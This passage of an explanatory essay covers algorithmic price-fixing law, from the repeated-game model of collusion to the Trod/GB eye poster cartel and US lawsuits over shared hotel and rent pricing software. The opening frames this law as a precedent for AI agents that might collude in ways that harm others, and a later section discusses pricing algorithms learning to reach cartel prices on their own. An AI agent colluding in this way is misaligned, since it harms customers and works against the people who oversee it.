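# Algorithmic pricing collusion in competition enforcement as a precedent for AI agent collusion

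## Tacit collusion, pricing algorithms and what competition law forbids

Algorithmic pricing collusion is coordination among competing firms, through software that sets or recommends their prices, that makes customers pay more than they would if the firms competed independently. Economists call such prices supracompetitive. The software, called a pricing algorithm, uses data such as stock, demand and rivals' prices. Firms in travel, entertainment, retail and platform services have adopted pricing algorithms over the past decade, according to *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a note that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote for the G7 countries. Competition authorities have spent roughly the same decade working out which uses of these algorithms break the law. Their record is a possible precedent for the wider problem of collusion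 among AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little human direction. These agents might coordinate in ways that harm others, inside a market or outside one.

In explicit collusion, rivals communicate and agree not to compete on price, output or customers. In tacit collusion, they keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without any agreement. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can see each other's prices, and each knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour. A cut would win no customers and cost both of them money, so neither cuts, even though they have never spoken. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, remark that "tacit coordination" would be a better name from a lawyer's point of view, since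 the parties need not communicate.

### When high prices hold without an agreement

Even an explicit cartel has to police itself, because no court will enforce an illegal contract. Each member is tempted to undercut the others, and only the prospect of losing future profits deters it. Firms that collude tacitly face the same tradeoff, so economists model both kinds of collusion as a repeated game.

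Suppose *n* firms sell an identical product at the same unit cost and set prices repeatedly. If all charge the monopoly price, the industry earns a profit of π each period and each firm gets π/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns all of π for one period. Its rivals then go back to competing, price falls to cost, and no firm earns more than a normal return from then on.

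To compare a single large gain with a long run of smaller ones, the model uses a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one dollar received next period. At an interest rate *R* per period, δ = 1/(1 + *R*). Keeping to the high price is worth

π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/*n*) / (1 − δ).

Undercutting is worth π. The high price therefore holds if (π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π. The π cancels, and what remains is

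δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For collusion to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.95 with twenty, whatever the size of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that adding firms makes collusion harder for two reasons: each firm has a smaller share to lose if collusion ends, and it can gain a larger share of the market by undercutting the others.

With twenty firms and a discount rate of 10% a year, whether collusion holds depends on how often the firms reprice. If they reprice once a year, δ is 1/1.10, or 0.909, which is below the 0.95 that twenty firms need to sustain collusion. If they reprice monthly, δ for one month is about 0.992, and collusion holds. Suppose the industry's monopoly profit is $20 million a year, or $1 million for each firm. Under yearly repricing, keeping to the high price has a present value of $11 million, while a year of undercutting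 earns $20 million. Under monthly repricing, keeping to the high price is worth about $10.5 million, but a firm that undercuts earns only about $1.7 million because the others respond after a month. The firms are equally patient in both cases, but faster retaliation makes undercutting less profitable.

Software can change prices far more often than once a month and monitor rivals' prices continuously. In a 2021 study summarised by the OECD, the Japan Fair Trade Commission identified these effects, more frequent interaction and greater transparency, as the ones that make a collusive outcome easier to reach and sustain.

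The model is rough. At a discount rate of 10% a year with monthly repricing, its condition permits collusion among as many as 126 firms, though hardly anyone would expect that many to find a common price without speaking. The inequality shows whether a firm would want to stay at a high price that everyone already charges, but doesn't explain how the firms reached that price. For any discount factor above the threshold, firms can sustain the monopoly price, any price between it and cost, or ordinary competition. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which of these outcomes an industry will settle on.

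Their report also works through several features of real markets that push the threshold up:

- **Entry.** If an outsider enters a two-firm market for a single period with probability μ and prices at cost, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − μ). An even chance of entry each period takes it to 0.67. The firms have less future profit to protect.
- **Demand shocks.** When demand swings above and below its average by a fraction ε, the temptation to cheat peaks in good periods, and two firms need a discount factor of (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).
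- **Hidden prices.** A firm that sees only its own sales cannot tell a cheating rival from a bad month. It has to start a price war now and then to keep the others honest, including after bad luck. In the version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, where demand sometimes vanishes altogether, collusion becomes impossible once the chance of that exceeds one half.
- **Unequal firms.** Differences in cost tend to hinder collusion. They often show up as unequal market shares, and in a two-firm market a firm with a share *s* needs a discount factor of 1 − *s*, so one with a fifth of the sales needs 0.8.

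Pricing software can make hidden prices visible and speed up retaliation, but it has no obvious effect on the obstacles posed by entry or unequal costs.

### The agreement requirement

Competition law does not forbid high prices as such. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, which courts read as requiring an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids both anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices. An agreement under Article 101 requires some form of communication and a "concurrence of wills", as the OECD puts it, while a concerted practice is practical cooperation between firms that falls short of an agreement. The Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 also covers both. The EU and UK rules therefore catch looser arrangements than the US rule does,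 but they still let firms adapt to what their competitors do or seem likely to do, provided that each firm decides for itself.

Once a US plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, which covers price fixing among competitors, the agreement is automatically illegal and the defendants cannot defend it by showing benefits. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits, which takes longer and is less predictable. EU law makes a similar distinction by treating some restrictions, including price fixing, as unlawful "by object". Neither US test applies without an agreement, so firms that coordinate tacitly do not violate Section 1, however high their prices go.

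Parallel pricing, where rivals charge the same or move together, is lawful on its own partly because it is weak evidence of an agreement. *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep* (Panner, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of parallel pricing that look alike from outside. Competitive sellers all raise prices when a shared cost goes up. One airline may copy another's checked-bag fee because the fee is profitable whatever the rest of the industry does. Panner uses the term "tacit collusion" only for price increases that are profitable because the other firms join in. A US plaintiff can prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence, but must show more than parallel behaviour. Lawyers call this additional evidence "plus factors". The evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

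A case about text messages shows how much parallel behaviour a court will tolerate. Between 2005 and late 2008, the four big US wireless carriers raised their price for a single text message from, commonly, 5 cents to 20 cents, in ten steps and while costs were falling. In an internal email, a T-Mobile executive called his company's latest increase "colusive" [sic]. Customers sued and lost before trial, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the result. Posner (2015) wrote in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* that "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not." The executive had also written that the other carriers' increases did not mean that T-Mobile had to follow, which suggests that the companies had no agreement.

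Panner, who represented Verizon in the case, thinks the carriers did not collude, even tacitly. Higher single-message prices pushed customers towards monthly bundles, which the carriers wanted anyway, and for most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint with no sign that it gained customers as a result. Panner has an interest in that reading, but the price gap does make the case a less clear example of unpunished tacit collusion.

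### Turner against Posner

The judge who wrote that opinion had spent most of his career arguing the opposite. The dispute goes back to 1962, when Donald Turner, then the leading US authority on antitrust, published an article on what counts as an agreement under the Sherman Act. Turner accepted that the statute's wording might cover firms that knowingly follow one another, but he objected that courts had no workable remedy. A court can order firms to stop meeting, but an order against tacit collusion would have to tell each firm to ignore how its rivals will respond to its prices, which a seller with few rivals cannot sensibly do. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (1996), an article in the *Antitrust Bulletin*, adds that Turner thought prices above the competitive level were inevitable in some markets.

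Richard Posner, then a young law professor, replied in 1969 that Section 1 should reach tacit collusion. By Panner's account, he had two reasons. First, the economist George Stigler had since shown that prices in a market with few sellers do not automatically rise to the monopoly level, so firms that reached that level had done something they could have avoided. Second, Posner thought the problem of remedies was less hopeless than Turner had suggested. He still believed in 2001 that Section 1 should reach tacit collusion, and called it "a detail" whether a collusive scheme had left evidence of actual communications.

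Kaplow (2011), another law professor, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*. It starts from the repeated game, a model that does not distinguish between firms that form a cartel in a hotel room and firms that merely understand their situation. In both cases, the harm to buyers depends on how high the price goes and for how long. On this account, Turner's objection fails because it leaves out deterrence. A large enough fine for coordinated pricing changes what is rational for a firm to do, so the court need not dictate a price. Kaplow also describes a "paradox of proof". Firms have less need to talk in markets where coordination is easier. Under a rule that punishes only communication, evidence that a market is highly prone to collusion can therefore help the defendants, even though customers there are in greater danger.

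Kaplow expanded the case into a book in 2013, and Posner turned against it after reading the book. He explained why in a 2015 opinion. If a seller could be prosecuted for charging the profit-maximising price whenever its rivals charged the same, it would need to know which lower price was safe. A court could tell it only by working out costs and a fair return, as regulators once did for public utilities. A newcomer that charged the going rate would also be a tacit colluder, so the rule might discourage the entry that brings prices down.

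Kaplow has the stronger argument about rationality, since fines change incentives all the time. But a fine deters the right conduct only if firms can tell what will be fined, and Posner's seller cannot. Kaplow is more concerned that courts will mistake competition for coordination and so discourage desirable conduct, but he argues that the burden of proof can be set with that risk in mind. The remaining question is largely how reliably a court can tell a coordinated price from a competitive one. US courts have not been willing to try. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", and the law still requires an agreement.

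### Four ways in which algorithms may matter

Pricing software strains that settlement in the way Kaplow's paradox would suggest, by making coordination easier in markets where firms once had to talk. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a background paper for a meeting of competition officials, asked whether authorities should revise the concepts of agreement and tacit collusion. By 2025 the OECD had sorted the G7 authorities' concerns into four categories, which differ in how much human agreement they involve.

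*Carrying out a cartel.* People agree on prices, and software applies the agreed rule, checks for cheating and adjusts to market changes without new talks. It also makes it harder for salespeople to secretly offer discounts. French and German officials have warned that software could generate occasional price differences to make a cartel look like competition. The agreement is as illegal as any other cartel, but using software may leave investigators fewer messages to find.

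In a *hub-and-spoke scheme*, competitors coordinate through a common third party, such as a vendor that sets prices for all of them or passes their confidential data between them. The legal argument depends on what the competitors knew about the arrangement and whether they accepted it.

*Vertical agreements* are made between firms at different levels of a supply chain, typically a manufacturer and its retailers. A manufacturer that wants to keep retail prices high can use software to detect retailers that discount and retaliate quickly. The European Commission has issued four decisions against consumer electronics makers that tracked online resale prices in this way. If other retailers use algorithms that match competitors' prices, a minimum price that binds a few retailers can also raise prices at retailers outside the agreement.

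*Autonomous learning.* Each firm separately instructs its own algorithm to maximise profit, and the algorithms arrive by trial and error at the prices a cartel would have chosen. No person intends this and no firm contacts another. The OECD calls the risk hypothetical and lists reasons for doubt: learning takes time and may cost a firm money, markets keep changing, and differences between firms and between their algorithms make cooperation harder. Companies and others that the Japanese authority consulted for a 2025 report thought such parallel conduct "somewhat unrealistic". If it does happen, the agreement requirement applies as it does to the two petrol stations, so high prices reached without contact between the firms are generally lawful.

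## Software that carries out an agreement made by people

When rivals agree on prices and then program software to charge them, a court or regulator has little trouble with the agreement requirement, because people have already made the agreement. The most detailed public account of such a cartel is a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The CMA (2016) found that Trod and GB eye, two sellers of posters and frames on Amazon's UK website, had agreed not to undercut each other and had both set repricing software to carry out the agreement. The decision quotes dozens of emails, which show that the arrangement needed a lot of attention even after the software was running.

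### The deal between Trod and GB eye

GB eye, a Sheffield firm with sales of almost £11 million a year, produced posters under licence from film studios, record companies and sports clubs. Trod, based in Birmingham, mainly sold toys online but also resold posters it bought from GB eye. In about March 2010 GB eye began to sell directly to consumers on Amazon, which made it a competitor of its own customers. Several of them complained, Trod most loudly, and GB eye did not want to lose Trod, its largest independent online customer.

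In March 2011 the employee who ran GB eye's online sales tried to placate Trod by cutting prices less. Orders dropped from 416 one Monday to 231 the next. He wanted a solution that would cost GB eye less, and by 24 March he and a senior manager at Trod had agreed that neither firm would undercut the other on posters and frames that both sold on Amazon UK, unless another seller was cheaper. The GB eye employee told colleagues that the aim was to "put prices up and share the sales".

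The deal nearly failed at the start. GB eye raised its prices overnight, but Trod's repricing software kept undercutting them. To check whether Trod had switched the software off, GB eye cut its prices on about five listings, and Trod's prices dropped below them again. Trod's manager replied that he had put GB eye on the software's "ignore list" but that the program had apparently failed to save the change. Less than three weeks later, he accused GB eye of not raising prices as promised, and threatened to take GB eye off the list and sell its posters at a loss.

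### How the software kept the prices level

GB eye's products appeared on around 16,000 Amazon listings, too many to reprice by hand every day. Its online sales manager had learned about repricing software from Trod, but he bought a different program than Trod used. The software went live on 14 April 2011. That afternoon he reported that GB eye's price was the same as Trod's on 99% of listings.

By default, GB eye's program priced 25 pence below the cheapest competing seller, but never below a minimum that GB eye had chosen. The program also had an option called rule 55, which matched the price of a named seller when that seller was the cheapest. GB eye entered Trod's Amazon seller number in rule 55. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody charged less, GB eye charged £3.99 too. If a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye could charge £3.50, which was below Trod's price but within the terms of the deal.

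Trod's program adjusted prices every 15 minutes according to "compete rules", such as undercutting rival sellers by a set percentage. The ignore list exempted named sellers from those rules, so once GB eye was on the list, Trod's prices responded only to other sellers.

GB eye's software therefore matched Trod's price, while Trod's software ignored GB eye's. On a listing with no other sellers, Trod's price could rise to the maximum Trod had set, but GB eye's would follow only up to its own maximum. If that was lower, GB eye undercut Trod without meaning to. In June 2011 Trod's manager complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap and disclosed that his own maximum was £5.09 with shipping. His counterpart agreed to raise GB eye's maximum. The managers still had to discuss how high prices should go, even though the software could keep them level.

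They also had to deal with faults. In August 2012 Amazon changed the interface from which GB eye's program read sellers' identities, so the program could no longer recognise Trod and began to undercut it. The following month Trod took GB eye off its ignore list and reported that prices were "collapsing". GB eye's manager asked repeatedly for screenshots. He suspected that his program was reacting to the market faster than Trod's, so that Trod kept seeing price gaps that soon closed. In October he set his program to match the lowest price, whoever the seller was. He expected to lose sales to other sellers, but he could be sure that he wouldn't undercut Trod.

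### How the case came to light

GB eye itself reported the cartel to the CMA. Under the CMA's leniency policy, a company that is first to report a cartel and cooperates can avoid any fine. GB eye secured a provisional place under the policy on 16 July 2015, about two weeks after the last known email about the deal, and gave the CMA documents and access to its staff. In December the CMA searched Trod's premises and the home of one of its officers. West Midlands Police carried out searches for the US Department of Justice at the same time.

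Trod admitted the infringement in July 2016, by which time it was insolvent. The CMA fined Trod £163,371, after a 20% discount for its admission and cooperation, and did not fine GB eye, according to the CMA's case page, *Online sales of posters and frames*. Daniel Aston, Trod's managing director, undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years.

The CMA did not have to decide whether the deal was an agreement or a concerted practice. It also did not have to prove that customers had paid more, because a promise not to undercut a competitor restricts competition by object. GB eye had mainly wanted to keep a customer happy, but that legitimate aim was no defence because GB eye pursued it by restricting price competition.

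### The American prosecutions

Price fixing is a crime in the United States, and individuals can go to prison for it. Three months before GB eye came forward, prosecutors charged David Topkins, a former executive of another online poster seller, over sales on Amazon's US site between September 2013 and January 2014. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, he and his co-conspirators adopted particular pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and wrote code that made the software follow their agreement. The law firm Cadwalader noted that the software was a commercial product that followed whatever rules a seller gave it. Topkins agreed to plead guilty, pay a $20,000 fine and cooperate with the investigation.

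Topkins admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) that he had discussed prices with representatives of other poster sellers. The agreement came from these conversations, so the court did not have to infer one from the software's behaviour.

The same investigation led to charges against Trod and Aston over the same months. Trod pleaded guilty. Aston remained a fugitive until Spanish police arrested him in May 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months*. He pleaded guilty in January 2019. The court gave him credit for about five months already served, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

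### The energy suppliers and their software company

Software can also carry out an agreement to divide customers. Economy Energy and E (Gas and Electricity), two British suppliers that mainly served households with prepayment meters, agreed not to target each other's customers through face-to-face sales. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that the agreement ran from January to September 2016 and broke the same Chapter I prohibition as the poster cartel.

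Each supplier needed to know which households the other served so that it could leave them alone. Utility Week reported that they shared customers' meter point details through systems that a third company, Dyball Associates, designed, implemented and maintained. Ofgem had also alleged in its provisional findings that these systems blocked customers from switching between the two suppliers (MoneySavingExpert, 2018). Such a block would make it hard for a salesperson on commission to break the agreement.

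The suppliers argued that they were a combined family business, which could have taken their arrangement outside the Chapter I prohibition because it covers arrangements between separate businesses. Ofgem rejected the argument and fined the three companies £870,000 in May 2019. The headline of City A.M.'s *Ofgem slaps suppliers Economy Energy and E with £850,000 fine* implies that only about £20,000 of this fell on Dyball. Although Dyball sold no energy and competed with neither supplier, Ofgem fined it as a facilitator, according to MLex's *Full decision in Ofgem information-sharing probe published* (2019).

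The software companies in the poster case fared better. GB eye's supplier had helped it configure the rule that matched Trod's prices, and staff at Trod's supplier had put GB eye back on the ignore list when Trod asked. The CMA considered investigating whether GB eye's supplier had facilitated the cartel but decided that this was not a priority, so it neither cleared the supplier nor found it liable. The CMA later warned software providers, in its small-business case study *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing*, that they too risk breaking the law if they help clients run price-fixing agreements.

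### Manufacturers that tracked retail prices

In July 2018, the European Commission fined Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer a total of more than €111 million in four decisions on vertical agreements in consumer electronics. The manufacturers had pressed online retailers to keep to the prices the manufacturers wanted. When their monitoring software showed that a retailer was discounting, they threatened it with measures such as cutting off supplies.

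Other software spread the effect, because many online retailers, including the largest, used algorithms that automatically adjusted their prices to those of competitors. Suppose that a discounter sells a speaker for €80 and three larger shops match the lowest price on the market. If the manufacturer forces the discounter to charge €100, the other three can follow within hours, though none of them has agreed to anything. The restriction imposed on the discounter is unlawful, but each of the larger shops may decide on its own to follow a competitor's price.

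### What software adds to a cartel

Software lets a cartel detect cheating sooner and control its salespeople more closely. The OECD says software also reduces accidental deviations from the agreed price.

The poster case partly supports this. Before the firms used software, GB eye's online sales manager had to send a colleague written instructions about which prices to raise, and the deal depended on that colleague applying them across thousands of products. Afterwards, one rule covered all the products. The software mainly saved the labour of watching 16,000 listings. Its speed probably mattered less. At ordinary interest rates, two firms meet the repeated-game model's condition for collusion even if they change prices only once a year, so Trod's 15-minute cycle was far quicker than the cartel needed.

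The claim about errors fits this case less well. The programs removed human mistakes but introduced other faults, including a setting that did not save and a rule that stopped working when Amazon changed its interface. Each fault looked like cheating to the other firm. Trod and GB eye resolved these problems because they could telephone each other, explain what had gone wrong and ask for proof. Firms that coordinated without speaking would have had no such way to tell whether a rival was cheating or its program had failed, and might have ended up in a price war.

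### What investigators had to work with

The gaps in the poster sellers' correspondence support the concern that software leaves investigators fewer messages to find. GB eye's manager explained that he and Trod wrote to each other when something was not working, and that silence probably meant the system was working. The emails that proved the cartel were therefore mostly about breakdowns, and more reliable software would have left investigators fewer emails.

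The OECD points out that analysing an algorithm can give investigators a new kind of evidence, and in the poster case the settings were useful. GB eye produced screenshots of rule 55 containing Trod's seller number. Trod's software supplier provided its user manual and described how the ignore list worked. On 16 April 2015 the two firms arranged a telephone call for 16:00. At 16:46 a Trod employee asked the supplier to put GB eye on the ignore list, and at 16:59 GB eye thanked Trod for resetting its end. The CMA had no record of what was said on the call, but it could infer the subject from the timing.

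Such evidence is not always kept. Trod also had an account with another repricing company, which generally kept no information about Trod's past use of its program. The CMA could not establish whether Trod had used that program for the cartel too.

Without the emails, the settings would have been much weaker evidence of an agreement. Matching one rival's price and ignoring another's were standard functions of these programs, and a seller might choose either without consulting anyone. The settings showed how the two firms carried out their agreement, but the CMA relied on the emails and the testimony of GB eye's manager to show that the agreement existed.

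### How far these cases reach

The law firm Bristows observes that in both poster cases, people made the illegal agreement and the software helped to implement it. The energy suppliers had also made their agreement before they used Dyball's systems to carry it out, and the electronics manufacturers pressured their retailers directly. None of these authorities had to decide whether software could form an agreement, or whether firms could reach one through software without any contact between people.

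If GB eye had instead chosen by itself to match Trod, and Trod had noticed and stopped undercutting it, customers might have paid the same prices. But a US court would have found no agreement, and the CMA would have had no contact between the firms on which to base a finding of concerted practice. Kaplow regards this distinction as arbitrary. The emails suggest, though, that the firms would have struggled to coordinate without talking, since they almost gave up in the first month even with a clear deal and each other's telephone numbers.

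However, the poster case may not be typical of software-run cartels. The CMA learned of it because a participant confessed, and could prove it because two managers had argued by email for four years. A cartel with better software and more discreet managers would be harder to find, so the small number of prosecutions is weak evidence of how common such cartels are.

US prosecutors have since suggested that they may be able to bring criminal cases against companies that use a shared pricing vendor, even if the companies never discussed prices with one another. *DOJ Open To Criminal Enforcement Against Pricing Software* (Perlman, 2026) reported that in May 2026 an official of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned that pricing software could lead to criminal enforcement if the companies using it know that their nonpublic data will help to set competitors' prices.

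## When US courts treat shared pricing software as an agreement

Competitors that never discuss prices may all buy pricing software from the same vendor. Each then has a vertical agreement with the vendor, and federal courts judge vertical agreements under the rule of reason, not the per se rule. In lawsuits over hotel rooms, apartments and medical bills, US courts have been deciding when a vendor's customers have also made an agreement among themselves.

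### The hub, the spokes and the rim

Lawyers compare competitors' use of a shared pricing vendor to a wheel. The vendor is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, a plaintiff can show only separate contracts with the same vendor.

Competitors can form a "rim", the agreement among themselves in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, without meeting. Suppose three hotels license a program that recommends room rates. If each would have licensed it regardless of what the other two did, there is no rim. But suppose the vendor tells each hotel that the other two are joining, that the program will use booking data from all three, and that none of them will undercut the others. If the hotels sign up on that understanding and follow the recommended rates, a court could find that they agreed to a common plan, even though they dealt only with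 the vendor.

Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of such an understanding. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices in Atlantic City, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explains how to make the case from circumstantial evidence. The plaintiff starts with parallel conduct and adds plus factors. The court names three main types: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances between the firms.

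In a market with few sellers, a motive to collude and an apparently irrational refusal to cut prices may prove little. Two petrol station owners could have both without ever having spoken. Evidence that competitors exchanged assurances or confidential data is harder to explain as independent conduct. Exchanging data can support an inference that the firms had an agreement, although it is not automatically illegal.

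How much a plaintiff must show also depends on the stage of the case. When defendants move to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make an agreement plausible. At summary judgment, after the parties have exchanged evidence, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. Most rulings on shared pricing software so far have come on motions to dismiss, so they show what a plaintiff must allege but don't establish what any program does.

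### The Las Vegas hotels

In 2023, hotel guests sued several casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, the company behind a room-pricing program called Rainmaker. The guests alleged that the hotels gave Rainmaker nonpublic data on their prices and occupancy and accepted most of its recommendations (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026, *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, a note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher). A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, in May 2024.

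On appeal, the guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim and, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, argued only that the hotels' individual licence agreements with Cendyn harmed competition "in the aggregate". The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in August 2025. It saw the licences as ordinary sales contracts that did not restrain a hotel's pricing, because they did not oblige the hotel to adopt any recommendation. The judges added in a footnote that the hotels could have agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but that would have been a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a claim the guests had waived.

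The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as finding that the hotels' independent decisions to use the same software were not an illegal agreement. That is a fair summary, but the guests had already dropped the claim that would have tested whether those decisions were independent.

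### The Atlantic City hotels

*Cornish-Adebiyi* involves the same vendor and software. Guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, sued over the rates they had paid since June 2018. A district judge dismissed the case in September 2024, finding that it closely resembled *Gibson* and that the alleged conspiracy had no rim. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026. According to *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

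The guests allege that Rainmaker connects directly to each hotel's systems and continuously collects its current room prices and occupancy, which the hotel does not publish. The program analyses this data with the same data from competing hotels and other information about supply and demand. Several times a day it calculates an "optimal" rate for each hotel and automatically uploads it to the hotel's system. The hotels accept the recommendations 90% of the time. To charge a different rate, a hotel needs a special override, which Cendyn reserves for "need and extreme circumstances" and only selected staff can use. Cendyn also scores each hotel on how often it overrides the program.

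According to the guests, Cendyn told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, they would have access to one another's confidential data through the algorithm and would get significantly higher prices than they could separately. In May 2020 a trade publication quoted a Cendyn vice-president urging hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. Cendyn also allegedly led discussions with hotel managers about how to avoid price wars. The alleged rim is the hotels' shared understanding, since the guests say each hotel knew that its recommended rates drew on its competitors' confidential data and that the competitors knew this too.

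The guests support their account with data from New Jersey's gambling regulator. Between 2017 and 2019, increases in average daily room rates ranged from about $15 at Bally's to $60 at Tropicana, while occupancy fell at every defendant hotel except the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018. In 2022 the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

The judges found this pattern suspicious because casino-hotels earn most of their money from gambling. An empty room costs a casino-hotel both the room rate and whatever the guest would have spent in the casino. With occupancy falling, the judges reasoned, at least some hotels should have cut their rates, unless each was confident that the others would not undercut it. They wrote that "we can think of no other explanation."

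Other explanations are possible. A hotel with better forecasts could have found that it would earn more by selling fewer rooms at a higher rate, whatever its competitors charged. The regulator's reports, which the judges cite, show that rooms grew from about 11% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to 19% in 2019, while the casinos' share fell from 72% to 55%. Discounting rooms to attract gamblers may therefore have become less worthwhile. The Hard Rock, one of the alleged conspirators, showed no clear trend in its prices. None of this defeats the complaint, which only has to be plausible, but the hotels can raise these points again once the court considers evidence.

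The hotels pointed out that they had adopted Rainmaker products at various times between 2004 and 2018, and that the Third Circuit had once found decisions only three months apart insufficiently parallel. The judges replied that the relevant conduct was the hotels' continuous use of the software from 2018 and the way their rates and occupancy then moved together, because the guests did not claim that the conspiracy began when the hotels bought the software. They added that software that learns from new data may become able to coordinate prices long after a firm buys it.

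This answer is reasonable, but the guests still have to prove that a hotel that bought the program in 2004 for its own reasons later learned how the program used competitors' data, and kept using the program on that understanding.

The hotels also argued that they had kept the final say over their prices, which nobody disputed. The judges relied on an old rule that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, whether or not they always stick to the agreement. The claim might have failed if the hotels had routinely ignored the recommendations, but the alleged 90% acceptance rate and the obstacles to overriding the program supported an inference of agreement. The acceptance rate, which comes from Cendyn's description of its clients, is ambiguous on its own because a hotel might follow good advice just as often. The rate is evidence of a conspiracy only if the hotels knew that the advice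 drew on their competitors' confidential data.

The district judge had wanted the guests to explain more precisely how the program used that data. The Third Circuit thought this unfair, because the guests could hardly describe proprietary software before they had access to evidence about it. The court said it was drawing no conclusions about how Rainmaker works. The case now goes back to the district court, where the guests will have to prove their allegations.

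### Whether the two rulings conflict

Goerlich and colleagues think the rulings may amount to a circuit split, a disagreement between appeals courts that the Supreme Court might resolve. The courts reached opposite results in cases involving the same vendor, product and industry. Arnold & Porter consider the rulings largely reconcilable, and their reading is more convincing because the courts decided different questions. The Ninth Circuit decided whether licences restrained trade, while the Third Circuit decided whether the guests had plausibly alleged an agreement among the hotels. A licence that leaves hotels free to choose their rates may not restrain trade, but those hotels can still agree with each other on how to set them.

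The allegations about data also differed. The Atlantic City guests alleged that Rainmaker pooled the hotels' data. The Las Vegas guests said that each hotel gave Cendyn its confidential data, but did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to make recommendations to another. The Ninth Circuit remarked that its analysis "might change" if they had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information among its customers.

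The courts could still come to disagree about what counts as sharing. The Atlantic City guests say each hotel sees only a recommended rate that reflects its competitors' bookings, not the bookings themselves. The Third Circuit considered this enough because each hotel benefited from its competitors' data. The Ninth Circuit's remark could mean the same, or it could mean that the software's customers must receive the data itself.

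No court has yet determined whether Rainmaker combines its customers' confidential data. The two groups of guests described the product differently, and that difference helped decide which group's lawsuit could continue. If the hotels ask the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's ruling, the Court might refuse because the facts haven't been established, or because it would rather let more appeals courts consider the question first.

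The Third Circuit's approach fits what many trial courts were already doing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) saw an emerging consensus that a claim can survive a motion to dismiss if users knowingly contribute sensitive information that the software uses to set prices for all of them. But results still vary. In March 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus*, one of the algorithmic pricing cases that Arnold & Porter list.

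### Yardi and the per se rule

Yardi Systems sells property management software, including a program that recommends rents. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, two former tenants sued Yardi and ten property managers in Washington state. According to Multifamily Dive, the defendants replied that ten companies had independently decided to license the same product. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik allowed the case to proceed, although the managers had not met as a group. He found that the tenants had plausibly alleged that the defendants used the software to share nonpublic rental rates and raise rents.

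Judge Lasnik also accepted that the per se rule could apply. He ruled that collusion through an algorithm can be classic price fixing, according to A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case*. A year earlier, a judge in Tennessee had chosen the rule of reason in the private litigation against RealPage, a competing rent-software company. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge in Washington applies per se treatment for algorithmic price-fixing claims*, Judge Lasnik thought the Tennessee judge had approached the question the wrong way and had cited no authority for doing so.

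The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason matters to the defendants because only the rule of reason would let them argue that the software helps landlords fill apartments or respond to changes in demand. Under either rule, the tenants have to prove an agreement.

In March 2026 the court in the Yardi case dismissed ten property managers based outside Washington for lack of jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026). On 13 October it largely refused Yardi's request for summary judgment and let the renters seek evidence from landlords, according to Riley's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* (2026). The renters then amended their complaint to add more landlord defendants, according to Beck's *Renters Add More Landlords To Yardi Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). The October ruling gives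 the renters more time to gather facts but is not a finding that there was a conspiracy.

### What Yardi's source code showed

In *Mach v. Yardi*, a separate case in California, the evidence differed greatly from the allegations. The renters alleged a "give to get" deal in which landlords gave Yardi their confidential rents, knowing that the software would use them to calculate rents for competitors, and received recommendations based on competitors' data in return. The renters called this data one of the key inputs to the pricing algorithm.

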